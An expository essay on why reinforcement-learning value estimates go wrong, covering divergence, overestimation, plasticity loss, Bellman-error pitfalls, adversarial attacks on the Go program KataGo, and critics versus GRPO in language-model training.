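In the corridor, the shared weight causes error because the agent has too little capacity. It needs two numbers and has one. Small value networks can have the same problem. Fu, Rybkin and Kumar (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Value-Based RL*, found that they tend to use the same features for situations that need different values, so fitting some transitions better makes the fit to others worse. They tested this by training networks of several sizes on batches of stored experience and measuring the TD error on transitions they had held back. Larger batches increased that error in small networks but reduced it in large ones. Error on both the training data and the held-back data fell as the networks grew.

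But adding weights does not always help. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reviews earlier work in which simply enlarging a value network made the agent perform worse. It proposes dividing the range of possible values into intervals and training the network to predict a probability for each, instead of training it to predict a single number using squared error. In an experiment on many variants of the Atari game Asteroids, agents trained this way improved more reliably with larger networks than agents trained on squared error.

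Extra capacity doesn't help if two states look the same to the agent. If B and C in the corridor are identical rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in, it has to give them the same value, however many weights it has. Remembering the previous room would let it tell them apart, just as a second video frame shows which way a ball is moving.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between value estimates to detect hidden information of this kind. If an agent's observations have the Markov property, a table learned from full returns and a table learned by TD(0) settle on the same values. In the corridor with identical rooms, they settle on 0.95 and 0.909. The agent can measure this gap without knowing any true values. However, the gap is just as large when the agent can tell the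 rooms apart but has only one weight for them, so the gap alone does not identify the cause.

Rarely visited states have less accurate estimates partly because the agent has less data about them, and partly because shared weights are fitted mostly to common states. Suppose eight of every nine episodes start at C and the other starts at B, so the agent visits C nine times for every visit to B. TD(0) then settles on a shared weight of about 0.989. The error at B rises from 0.009 to 0.089, while the weighted error across the two states, the usual measure of accuracy, falls from 0.065 to 0.030. This average can therefore improve even when the estimate gets worse at a rare state where errors matter most, such as the edge of a cliff.

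When an agent improves its policy, its value estimates become out of date. In the corridor, an estimate for C that is exact under random moves becomes 0.26 too low when the agent switches to always moving right. Many agents make this problem worse by storing their experience in a replay buffer and training on it repeatedly. This reduces the new data they need, but much of what they train on comes from old policies. Fu and colleagues calculated how often an agent reuses its early experience in a typical simulated robot task, where it starts with 5,000 recorded steps, collects up to a million, and trains on 512 at a time. It trains on each of the first 5,000 steps about 2,700 times.

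*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) describes two results of this repetition. The network can fit the stored data closely and still have large TD errors on data from the current policy. It can also become less able to learn new targets, a problem called loss of plasticity. If the policy stops changing, the estimates can catch up with it.

### Is the agent always smaller than its world?

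Larger networks, better memory and more data can each reduce some of these errors. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that in many problems the world is far too big for any agent to remove them all, which they call the big world hypothesis. In an account of a talk by Javed, Amii (2023), an AI research institute in Alberta, wrote that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the optimal value function or policy. Such an agent does better to keep learning, adjusting its limited set of weights to suit its current situation, which researchers call tracking.

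Some formal versions of the big world hypothesis simply impose a limit on the agent's capacity, which leaves them open to the objection that a designer could build a bigger agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead treats the agent as part of the environment. Since the environment contains the agent and everything else, it has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes.

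An agent smaller than its world can still have correct values, because it only needs to store the value of each state, and values can be much simpler than the world they describe. For example, suppose an agent always moves right along a corridor of a million squares, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of each square is 0.9 to the power of one less than the number of steps to the goal, so the agent can calculate it exactly from the discount factor and its distance from the goal. The error is permanent only if the values are too complicated for the agent to store. That seems likely in a world full of other agents of similar size, whose choices affect its reward and which it can't simulate in detail, but the claim needs evidence from those particular environments.

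Even where the claim is true, it means only that some estimates will be wrong at any moment, not that any particular one has to stay wrong. If every episode in the corridor started at C for a long time, the shared weight would move to 1, which is exactly right for C. If episodes then started at A again, the weight would drift back toward 0.909. We also can't infer the size of the errors from this argument, and an agent can choose correctly with wrong values, as in the corridor. If human evaluations are learned values, we should therefore expect some of them to be wrong, but we can't work out from the size of the world which ones are wrong or whether more experience would correct them.

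*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues, more radically, that research on agents that never stop learning should use environments with no fixed optimal policy or value function, since finding one would end learning. This is a choice about which problems to study. In a Markov decision process, a fixed policy has a definite value function even if no agent can store it, so we can still ask how far an estimate is from the truth.

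There is little direct evidence either way. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue that a small agent has to be selective about what information it takes in and keeps. They also find that the artificial environments built to test such agents change in unnatural ways and poorly represent a small agent in a big world. A better test would keep the environment the same, make the agent progressively larger, and check whether its error levels off above zero.

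### Long tasks and accumulated error

Even with plenty of capacity and data, an agent can make large value errors in a long task. With one-step TD, each estimate depends on the next one, so errors pass backward from state to state. Suppose each update adds 0.01 to the error from the next state. Without discounting, the estimate is 0.01 too high one step from the end and 5.12 too high at 512 steps. With 64-step returns, errors pass through only eight updates over the same distance, so the estimate is 0.08 too high if each update still adds 0.01. Discounting limits the total error to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 but 10 for γ = 0.999. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but Q-learning tends to overestimate because it always uses the highest value available.

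*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. The researchers trained Q-learning networks with either one-step or 64-step targets on data that covered the whole lock evenly. They varied the length of the lock from 256 to 4,096 states.

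As the lock got longer, performance fell faster with one-step targets. The two kinds of network had similar TD errors, but the one-step networks' Q-values were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end of the lock. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower-changing targets helped little or not at all. The experiment is strong evidence for accumulated error because the researchers could calculate the true values, which are the same for both kinds of network.

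Park and colleagues then looked for the same problem in four harder simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned offline, meaning they trained on recorded data and could not collect more. The data sets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps, and the largest was about 1,000 times the usual size. The team tested four standard methods, one of which only imitated the recorded actions.

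None of the methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. Success rates often stopped rising far below 100%. Training one of the methods with networks of up to 591 million weights, 35 times the original size, improved some results but did not solve the tasks. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts, so the recordings probably contained what the agents needed.

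Switching from one-step to n-step returns, with the same networks, raised the rate of improvement and the final success rate on many of the tasks. The team's own method, SHARSA, had the best results. It picks a subgoal several steps ahead, estimates the value of reaching it, and uses a second policy to get there. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

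Inaccurate values explain only part of the failure. On the eight cubes, choosing subgoals mattered even for agents that only imitated the recordings and learned no values. The policy is also hard to learn in long tasks, because the best action can depend on a distant goal in complicated ways. Using n-step returns with recorded data also has a drawback, because it assumes that the recorded actions were close to the best ones over each short stretch.

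Park's companion essay, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, argues that current methods do not extend well to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that n-step returns shorten the chain of value estimates only by a constant factor. With 64-step returns, a 4,096-step task still has 64 links in that chain. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) instead proposes a divide-and-conquer method that computes the value of a long path by combining the values of its two halves. Repeated halving reduces 4,096 steps to one in 12 rounds, so errors have far fewer chances to build up.

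Rybkin and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about learning values with TD. They set out to challenge the common belief that such methods behave unpredictably as researchers add data and computing power. They trained agents on 12 simulated control tasks and varied the number of updates the agent makes for each new step of data, σ. The amount of data needed to reach a given return closely followed the formula

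D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^a

D_min is the amount of data the agent needs however many updates it makes, and β and a are constants the researchers fitted to the results. The best batch size and learning rate also followed simple formulas, and both fell as σ rose. The team used these formulas to predict how best to divide a budget between data and computing. The predictions were accurate for the two largest budgets, which the team had left out of the fit. Fu and colleagues later added network size to the formula. They found that, for a given budget, increasing only the number of updates used 11% more data than the best combination, and increasing only network size used 26% more.

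| | Park and colleagues | Rybkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed recordings of up to 1 billion steps | Collected by the agent as it learns |
| Tasks | Four long robot tasks, with success defined as reaching a goal | 12 simulated control tasks |
| Measure | Success rate as data increases | Data and computing needed to reach a chosen return |
| Result | Standard methods level off well below 100% | The requirements follow simple formulas |

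The results are compatible, because Rybkin's formula gives how much data and compute agents need to reach a return they can attain, not whether more data would eventually get them to any given level. A method can improve predictably and still stop short of solving a task. Rybkin and colleagues also used fairly small networks and list offline learning as future work. Sergey Levine and Aviral Kumar co-wrote both papers.

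Researchers disagree about what limits value learning. Rybkin's and Fu's teams think the main obstacle is overfitting and instability, which a well-chosen batch size and learning rate can control. Park and colleagues varied both settings, the network design and several other settings, but none of the changes consistently removed the plateau, which they blame on the length of the chain. However, they did not use Rybkin's formulas to choose their settings, and Rybkin's team did not test tasks as long as theirs. Researchers could test whether good settings are enough by fitting the formulas to short combination locks, using them to train agents on longer ones, and measuring the errors in the Q-values.

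## How value learning fails, how to detect it and what repairs it

In the instability that Rybkin's and Fu's teams try to control, value estimates can grow without limit, settle too high, or stop responding to new data. These failures have different causes and need different repairs, and they often don't show up in the error that an agent minimizes in training.

### Values that grow without limit

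Value estimates can grow without limit even when every true value is 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows how, using an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with two states and no rewards. In a simple version, the agent moves from the first state to the second and stays there. One weight, w, sets both estimates: w for the first state and 2w for the second. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 makes both estimates exact.

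Suppose the agent trains only on the step from the first state to the second, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The TD error is

0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

The update adds 0.1 × 0.8w = 0.08w, which multiplies w by 1.08. The update is meant to bring the first estimate closer to its target, but the target depends on the same weight and rises faster. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates.

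Training on the second state would push w back down. The TD error there is 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w, and the state's feature is 2, so each update multiplies w by 0.96. If both states are updated equally often, w still grows, because 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.04. Two updates at the second state for each one at the first are just enough to make w shrink. An agent that learned from its own behavior would spend nearly all its time in the second state, so w would shrink to 0. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in a similar example in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), canceling one update at the first state takes 24 at the second.

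Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad:

- Function approximation: the two states share a weight. In a table, raising the first estimate would leave the second alone, and the first would settle at 0.9 times the second.
- Bootstrapping: the target contains the estimate 2w. The full return is 0, and learning from it would multiply w by 0.9 at each update.
- Off-policy learning: the agent trains on the two states in different proportions from those in which its policy visits them.

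Removing any one of the three stops the divergence in this example, but practical agents often keep all of them. DQN (deep Q-network), the system that learned Atari games from pixels in 2013, uses a neural network, one-step Q-learning targets, and a replay buffer of steps taken by older policies.

DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on small random samples from it, which mix many situations. Successive steps in a game look much alike, so a network that trained on them in order would keep fitting the current situation at the expense of others.

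DQN also uses a target network, a copy of the value network used only to compute targets. The copy stays fixed while the main network learns, and the agent refreshes it periodically. In the two-state example, the target for the first state stays at 1.8 times the value w had at the last refresh. If the agent refreshes the copy every 10 updates, 100 updates multiply w by about 66 instead of 2,200, so w still diverges, but more slowly.

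To measure how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards stayed between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Any larger estimate had to be wrong, and they called such cases soft divergence.

| Agents | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
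| Plain Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Plain Q-learning, one-step targets | 94% |
| Plain Q-learning, ten-step targets | 21% |
| Plain Q-learning, small networks | 53% |
| Plain Q-learning, larger networks | 67% |
| Double Q-learning with a target network | about 10% |

Double Q-learning, described below, is a repair for overestimation. Sampling high-error steps more often, which makes the data more off-policy, also increased soft divergence. No run's estimates became infinite, though many rose above a million before falling back below 100. The two-state example recovers in the same way if the agent has the flexibility to adjust a second number, u, as well as w, and estimates the values as w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). Flexibility did not prevent the initial rise, however, since larger networks had more impossible values even though they scored better.

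The bound of 100 is a useful check because it can be used without knowing the true values. Anyone who knows the largest possible reward can divide it by 1 − γ and watch for estimates above the result. Runs whose estimates exceeded the bound tended to score worse.

Longer returns reduce the agent's dependence on its own estimates, which is why ten-step targets helped so much. Another approach controls how each update spreads through the network. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) worked out approximately when an update to a network shrinks the largest error, as it does in a table, and when it can increase that error. They used this analysis to design an algorithm that trained stably on simulated robot tasks without a target network or a second Q-function and performed near or above the best methods of the time.

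### Values that are too high

Suppose an agent has two actions in some state, both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal odds. Each estimate is right on average, but Q-learning uses the higher of the two, which is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 when both errors are negative. The higher estimate therefore averages (3 × 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, an overestimate called maximization bias. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998, because at least one error is almost always positive.

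Bootstrapping then passes the bias to earlier states. If every later state has two actions with errors like these, the estimate v for a state whose true value is 0 settles where v = 0.9(v + 0.5), which gives v = 4.5.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates choosing an action from valuing it. The agent learns two estimates for each action, A and B, from different data. It picks the action with the highest A and uses B as its value. Because the errors in B are independent of the errors in A, the error in B for the chosen action averages 0 and the bias disappears. In the DQN version, the main network picks the action and the target network supplies its value. Their errors are not fully independent, because the target network is an old copy of the main network.

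In tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, many agents train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. This can make the estimate too low. The last method in the table picks an action by A and then uses the lower of A and B.

| Average estimate of the best action's value | Both actions worth 0 | One worth 0.5, the other 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.5 |
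| Higher of two single estimates | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Pick by A, value by B | 0 | 0.375 |
| Pick by A, use the lower of A and B | −0.25 | 0.125 |

In the second column, double Q-learning's estimate is slightly too low because it sometimes picks the worse action and then values that action correctly. The lower-of-two rule is much further off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this rule can make agents too pessimistic when they are very uncertain. An agent that underrates an action tends to avoid it, so it may never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

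All three methods pick the worse action a quarter of the time in the second column because none of them reduces the noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, treat this as a separate source of instability. When two actions have nearly equal values, even small, unbiased errors can change which one the agent takes and therefore what data it collects next. Averaging several networks reduces the noise.

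They also describe how one reward can repeatedly inflate an estimate. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives a reward of r and reaches a similar state. Raising the Q-value of a in the old state also raises it in the new one, because the network generalizes between similar states. Action a is then more likely to have the maximum Q-value used in the target, which raises the original Q-value further. If the agent keeps replaying this step, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 100 when r = 1 and γ = 0.99, even if the reward comes only once.

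As evidence, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions, and counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state matched the one the agent had just taken. They found a strong bias toward a match. This fits their account but does not prove it, because good play often repeats actions, so accurate values would also produce matches. The mechanism can't explain the estimates above a million in the Atari experiments either. Rewards there never exceeded 1, so this loop alone could not have pushed estimates above 100.

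### Networks that learn less readily

Long training on changing targets can also cause loss of plasticity, so the network learns new targets more slowly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists three causes. Some units output 0 for every input, and training then no longer changes them. Weights can grow very large. The network's features can also become so similar that few distinct ones remain.

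An agent that replays its early experience thousands of times can also overfit to it in ways that hamper later learning.

Researchers directly test how readily a network can learn something new, because the training error does not show this. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) took a critic during training and trained it for a fixed number of steps to match its current outputs shifted by random amounts. They measured plasticity as the fraction of the initial error that this training removed. The score is near 1 if the network can still learn freely and near 0 if it hardly learns the new targets.

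They trained agents on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk. The agents used soft actor-critic, a method that learns from a replay buffer. The researchers added random noise to the agents' observations or actions and compared four versions:

- the standard method
- layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network to a steady scale
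- resets, which give the actor and critics new random weights every 200,000 steps
- both changes together

An agent that resets its networks does not start from nothing, because it keeps the replay buffer and can relearn from it.

Across the three tasks combined, resets alone worked best at every level of observation noise, and their advantage grew with the noise. The gains came from the two harder tasks. On the four-legged robot, most runs that did no better than random actions had lost nearly all their plasticity. On the two-legged walker, however, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Under action noise, resets still beat the standard method, but their advantage did not grow with the noise.

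On the four-legged robot with the most observation noise, the standard agents' Q-values diverged as well as the agents losing plasticity, and the researchers concluded that in the hardest settings divergence did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity. A reset removes both inflated values and unresponsive units, so its success does not show which one caused the failure. Layer normalization, which mainly prevented divergence and still allowed some loss of plasticity, did worse than resets under observation noise. This suggests that losing plasticity does harm separately from divergence, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, with five runs of each version.

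Resets can also discard useful learning. Resetting only the inactive units is a gentler repair. Chen and colleagues propose a simple warning sign, the spike ratio, which measures how much a few extreme weights dominate each layer. They saw such weights develop when agents reused their data heavily.

### Why a small Bellman error proves little

An agent can measure the error it trains on, but not the error that matters. Write Q for the true action values and Q̂ for the estimates. The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and its expected target, which is the average TD error with the sign reversed:

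B(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − E[r + γQ̂(s′, a′)]

The value error is the difference between the estimate and the truth, Δ(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a). The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting that equation gives

B(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error therefore depends on the difference between the value errors at two successive steps, so similar errors mostly cancel. If every estimate is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1.

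An ending can expose such an offset. In the corridor, nothing comes after the goal, so the target for C is exactly 1. If the estimate for C were 10 too high, its Bellman error would be 10. In a task where endings are rare or never happen, the offset is hard to detect because nearly all the errors it causes are only 0.1.

If the Bellman error is at most b for every state and action, the value error is still guaranteed to be at most b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ = 0.99. The condition must hold for every state and action that the policy could reach, and a fixed set of recorded data seldom includes them all.

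Fujimoto and colleagues proved in 2022 that with incomplete data, estimates can have zero Bellman error on every recorded step and still be wrong by any amount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a small case with γ = 0.9. An engine has low or high mileage, and its owner can keep it or replace it. The owner's policy is to replace only high-mileage engines. The records include no such replacement, so nothing corrects the estimate for that choice if it is, say, 10 too high.

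| Mileage and action | In the data | True value | Estimate | Value error | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 | 0 |
| Low, replace | yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 | 0 |
| High, keep | yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 | 0 |
| High, replace | no | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 | 2.64 |

Keeping a high-mileage engine leads to the missing choice one step later, so its estimated value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 too high. The other two estimates include part of this error because low mileage can lead to high mileage. All three estimates are consistent with the ones that follow them, so only the missing choice has a Bellman error, and the agent has no data to measure it.

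The owner in this example would still make the right choices, because the estimates rank the actions correctly. If the missing estimate were 10 too low instead, the recorded Bellman errors would again be 0, but the ranking at high mileage would reverse, with keeping the engine at −4.92 and replacing it at −5.69. The owner would then keep running an engine that should be replaced.

For the same reason, consistency among a person's evaluations is weak evidence that they predict accurately. They may all depend on one expectation the person has never tested.

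### Checking values against results

To measure value error, we have to compare estimates with actual returns. The simplest way is to run the policy many times from a chosen state and average the returns. If the returns have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.1, and four times as many rollouts would halve that error. The rollouts should be new, since the network may have fitted the random outcomes in its training data.

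The rollouts also have to use the same discount factor and policy as the estimates, including any random steps the policy takes, as with the SARSA agent near the cliff. In a long task, a rollout has to stop somewhere. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size, so stopping there loses little.

A similar issue can corrupt the values during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes episodes that truly end from those that a time limit cuts off. If the corridor agent runs out of time as it arrives at B, the value of B is still 0.9. Training code that treats the cutoff as a true ending uses 0 instead, and bootstrapping carries the error back to A.

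Evaluators can't run rollouts from every state, so they also look for patterns across many states. One method is to group states by estimated value and compare each group's estimate with its average return. If a game program estimates a 90% chance of winning from each of 1,000 positions, it should win about 900 of those games. A program that passes this test is well calibrated. The test quickly reveals estimates that are all too high or too low by the same amount, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. The program would still win about 900 games if half the positions were certain wins and the other half had only an 80% chance.

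For an agent that chooses actions by comparing their values, ranking the actions correctly matters more than estimating each value accurately. To test the ranking, an evaluator can start several times from the same state, force a different first action each time, let the policy continue, and compare the returns. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that some runs of plain Q-learning with values around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum, still played reasonably well, apparently because the actions were ranked roughly correctly. But even a small error can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values. Each such reversal loses little reward, so the size of the gap between the actions matters as well as the number of reversals.

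All these checks can miss a serious error if the evaluator tests only ordinary states. The evaluator also has to test unusual states, either by constructing them or by training another program to find them.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such a search against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves.

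The team trained an opponent, called the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply. It trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

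They trained a second adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This one coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also beats the original version of KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
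| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo's value estimates for these positions are badly wrong. For most of a typical game, the value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. More search helped because it sometimes reached the capture, but a search that stops before the capture still relies on the faulty estimate.

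The adversary's strategy is simple enough for a human Go expert to use without a computer's help. One of the researchers, who is such an expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games online against a top-ranked KataGo program. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

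KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. The existing adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against an improved network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses. The first was the developers' own, after much more training. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new adversaries against each:

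| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, last adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, separate adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder. The adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The separate adversary in the table won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But none of the defenses removed the weakness, and every attack in the table used some form of ring. The researchers also found a new kind of attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In this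 attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. In self-play, both sides have the same weakness, so neither learns to attack a ring, and the value network rarely trains on games where one is captured. The transformer results make it unlikely that the convolutional network alone is the cause. Missing data is not the whole explanation either, since networks trained on many ring positions still failed when the ring's size or the stones inside it changed. Human players find these variations no harder to defend against.

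These results show that a network can play Go better than any human on average and still misjudge an easily recognized kind of position with near certainty. KataGo's games against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness, and its developers and users had not found it in about three years of public use. An opponent that was searching for errors exposed it, although an agent that searches for actions with high estimated values can also run into such errors by itself.

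Defending against any fixed attack took little computing. An evaluator therefore learns little by testing a repaired network on the attack that prompted the repair, and has to search for a new attack each time. In the nine-round arms race, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

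## Value estimates in training language models

KataGo uses its value network to choose moves during a game. Developers of language models mostly use value estimates only in training, and many don't use a learned value function at all. They can train a critic, often as large as the language model, or judge each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers became the more common method in 2025. In 2026, several teams have tried to make critics accurate enough to justify the extra computing resources.

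### A critic that scores every token

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, after the last token, from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like it. Every answer ends, so developers can set γ to 1. If a correct answer then earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

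Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that developers long used to train chatbots on human preferences. Its critic is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number at each token position. The model writes a batch of answers, the critic's estimates give each token an advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, which works only while the policy stays close to the one that wrote the answers. It therefore maximizes the average of

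min[ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ]

Here Aₜ is the token's advantage, ρₜ (rho) is its new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits ρₜ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 10%, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective any further.

PPO calculates the advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's TD errors:

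Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ works as it does in TD(λ), so the advantage ranges from the TD error alone at λ = 0 to the actual return minus the critic's estimate at λ = 1.

Small changes in λ matter a great deal in long answers. With λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later has its weight reduced by a factor of more than 10²², so early tokens learn almost entirely from the critic's guesses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use a rule from an earlier method that adapts λ to the length of the answer, H:

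λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

At the first token of a long answer, the actual return then has a weight of about e^(−1/α), whatever the answer's length. The weight is 0.51 for α = 1.5 and 0.14 for α = 0.5.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

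Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. The group's average reward is an estimate of the prompt's value, so GRPO does use a value estimate, but only for the starting state. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that this average becomes a poorer estimate for later tokens.

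Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

Suppose the second answer has four steps, and a critic estimates the chance of success before each one. The estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at the second step, where the model makes a mistake.

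| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate before the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Advantage from the critic, λ = 0 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage from the critic, λ = 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.48 | −0.15 | −0.1 |
| Advantage from the critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Advantage from GRPO | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With λ = 0, the critic puts −0.4 on the mistake and rewards the good first step. GRPO penalizes all four steps equally.

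If the critic is right, 60% of answers that begin with step 1 succeed, so their advantages under GRPO average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2. Over many answers, GRPO therefore also makes step 1 more likely. But each answer's advantage is either +1 or −1, so even the average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.1. An accurate critic with λ = 0 gives step 1 an advantage with the correct sign from a single answer.

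An inaccurate critic does little lasting harm when λ = 1. An error in its estimate raises or lowers the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same amount. Because the probabilities of those tokens must add up to 1, the effects of this shift cancel on average, so the error makes the updates noisier but does not bias them. With a smaller λ, the critic's errors can also bias the updates.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

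Parthasarathi and colleagues explain why accurate critics are hard to train. The critic has to estimate a value at every token, but it gets only one reward, at the end of an answer. The policy is already good when this training starts, but the critic often starts as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers. The critic then has to become accurate while the policy keeps changing.

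The critic also takes up a lot of memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a critic with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB, including the extra numbers stored during training.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, persuaded many developers that they could do without a learned value function, or critic. Patel summarized DeepSeek's objections to critics in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The first is that there are so many possible partial answers that their values may be too hard to learn. The second is that a model often starts with a wrong idea and later corrects it. This too concerns how hard values are to learn, since the value of a partial answer already includes the chance of recovering from a mistake. DeepSeek's experiments also left room for doubt, because the R1 paper compared only λ = 0.95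 and λ = 1 for long answers, according to *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026).

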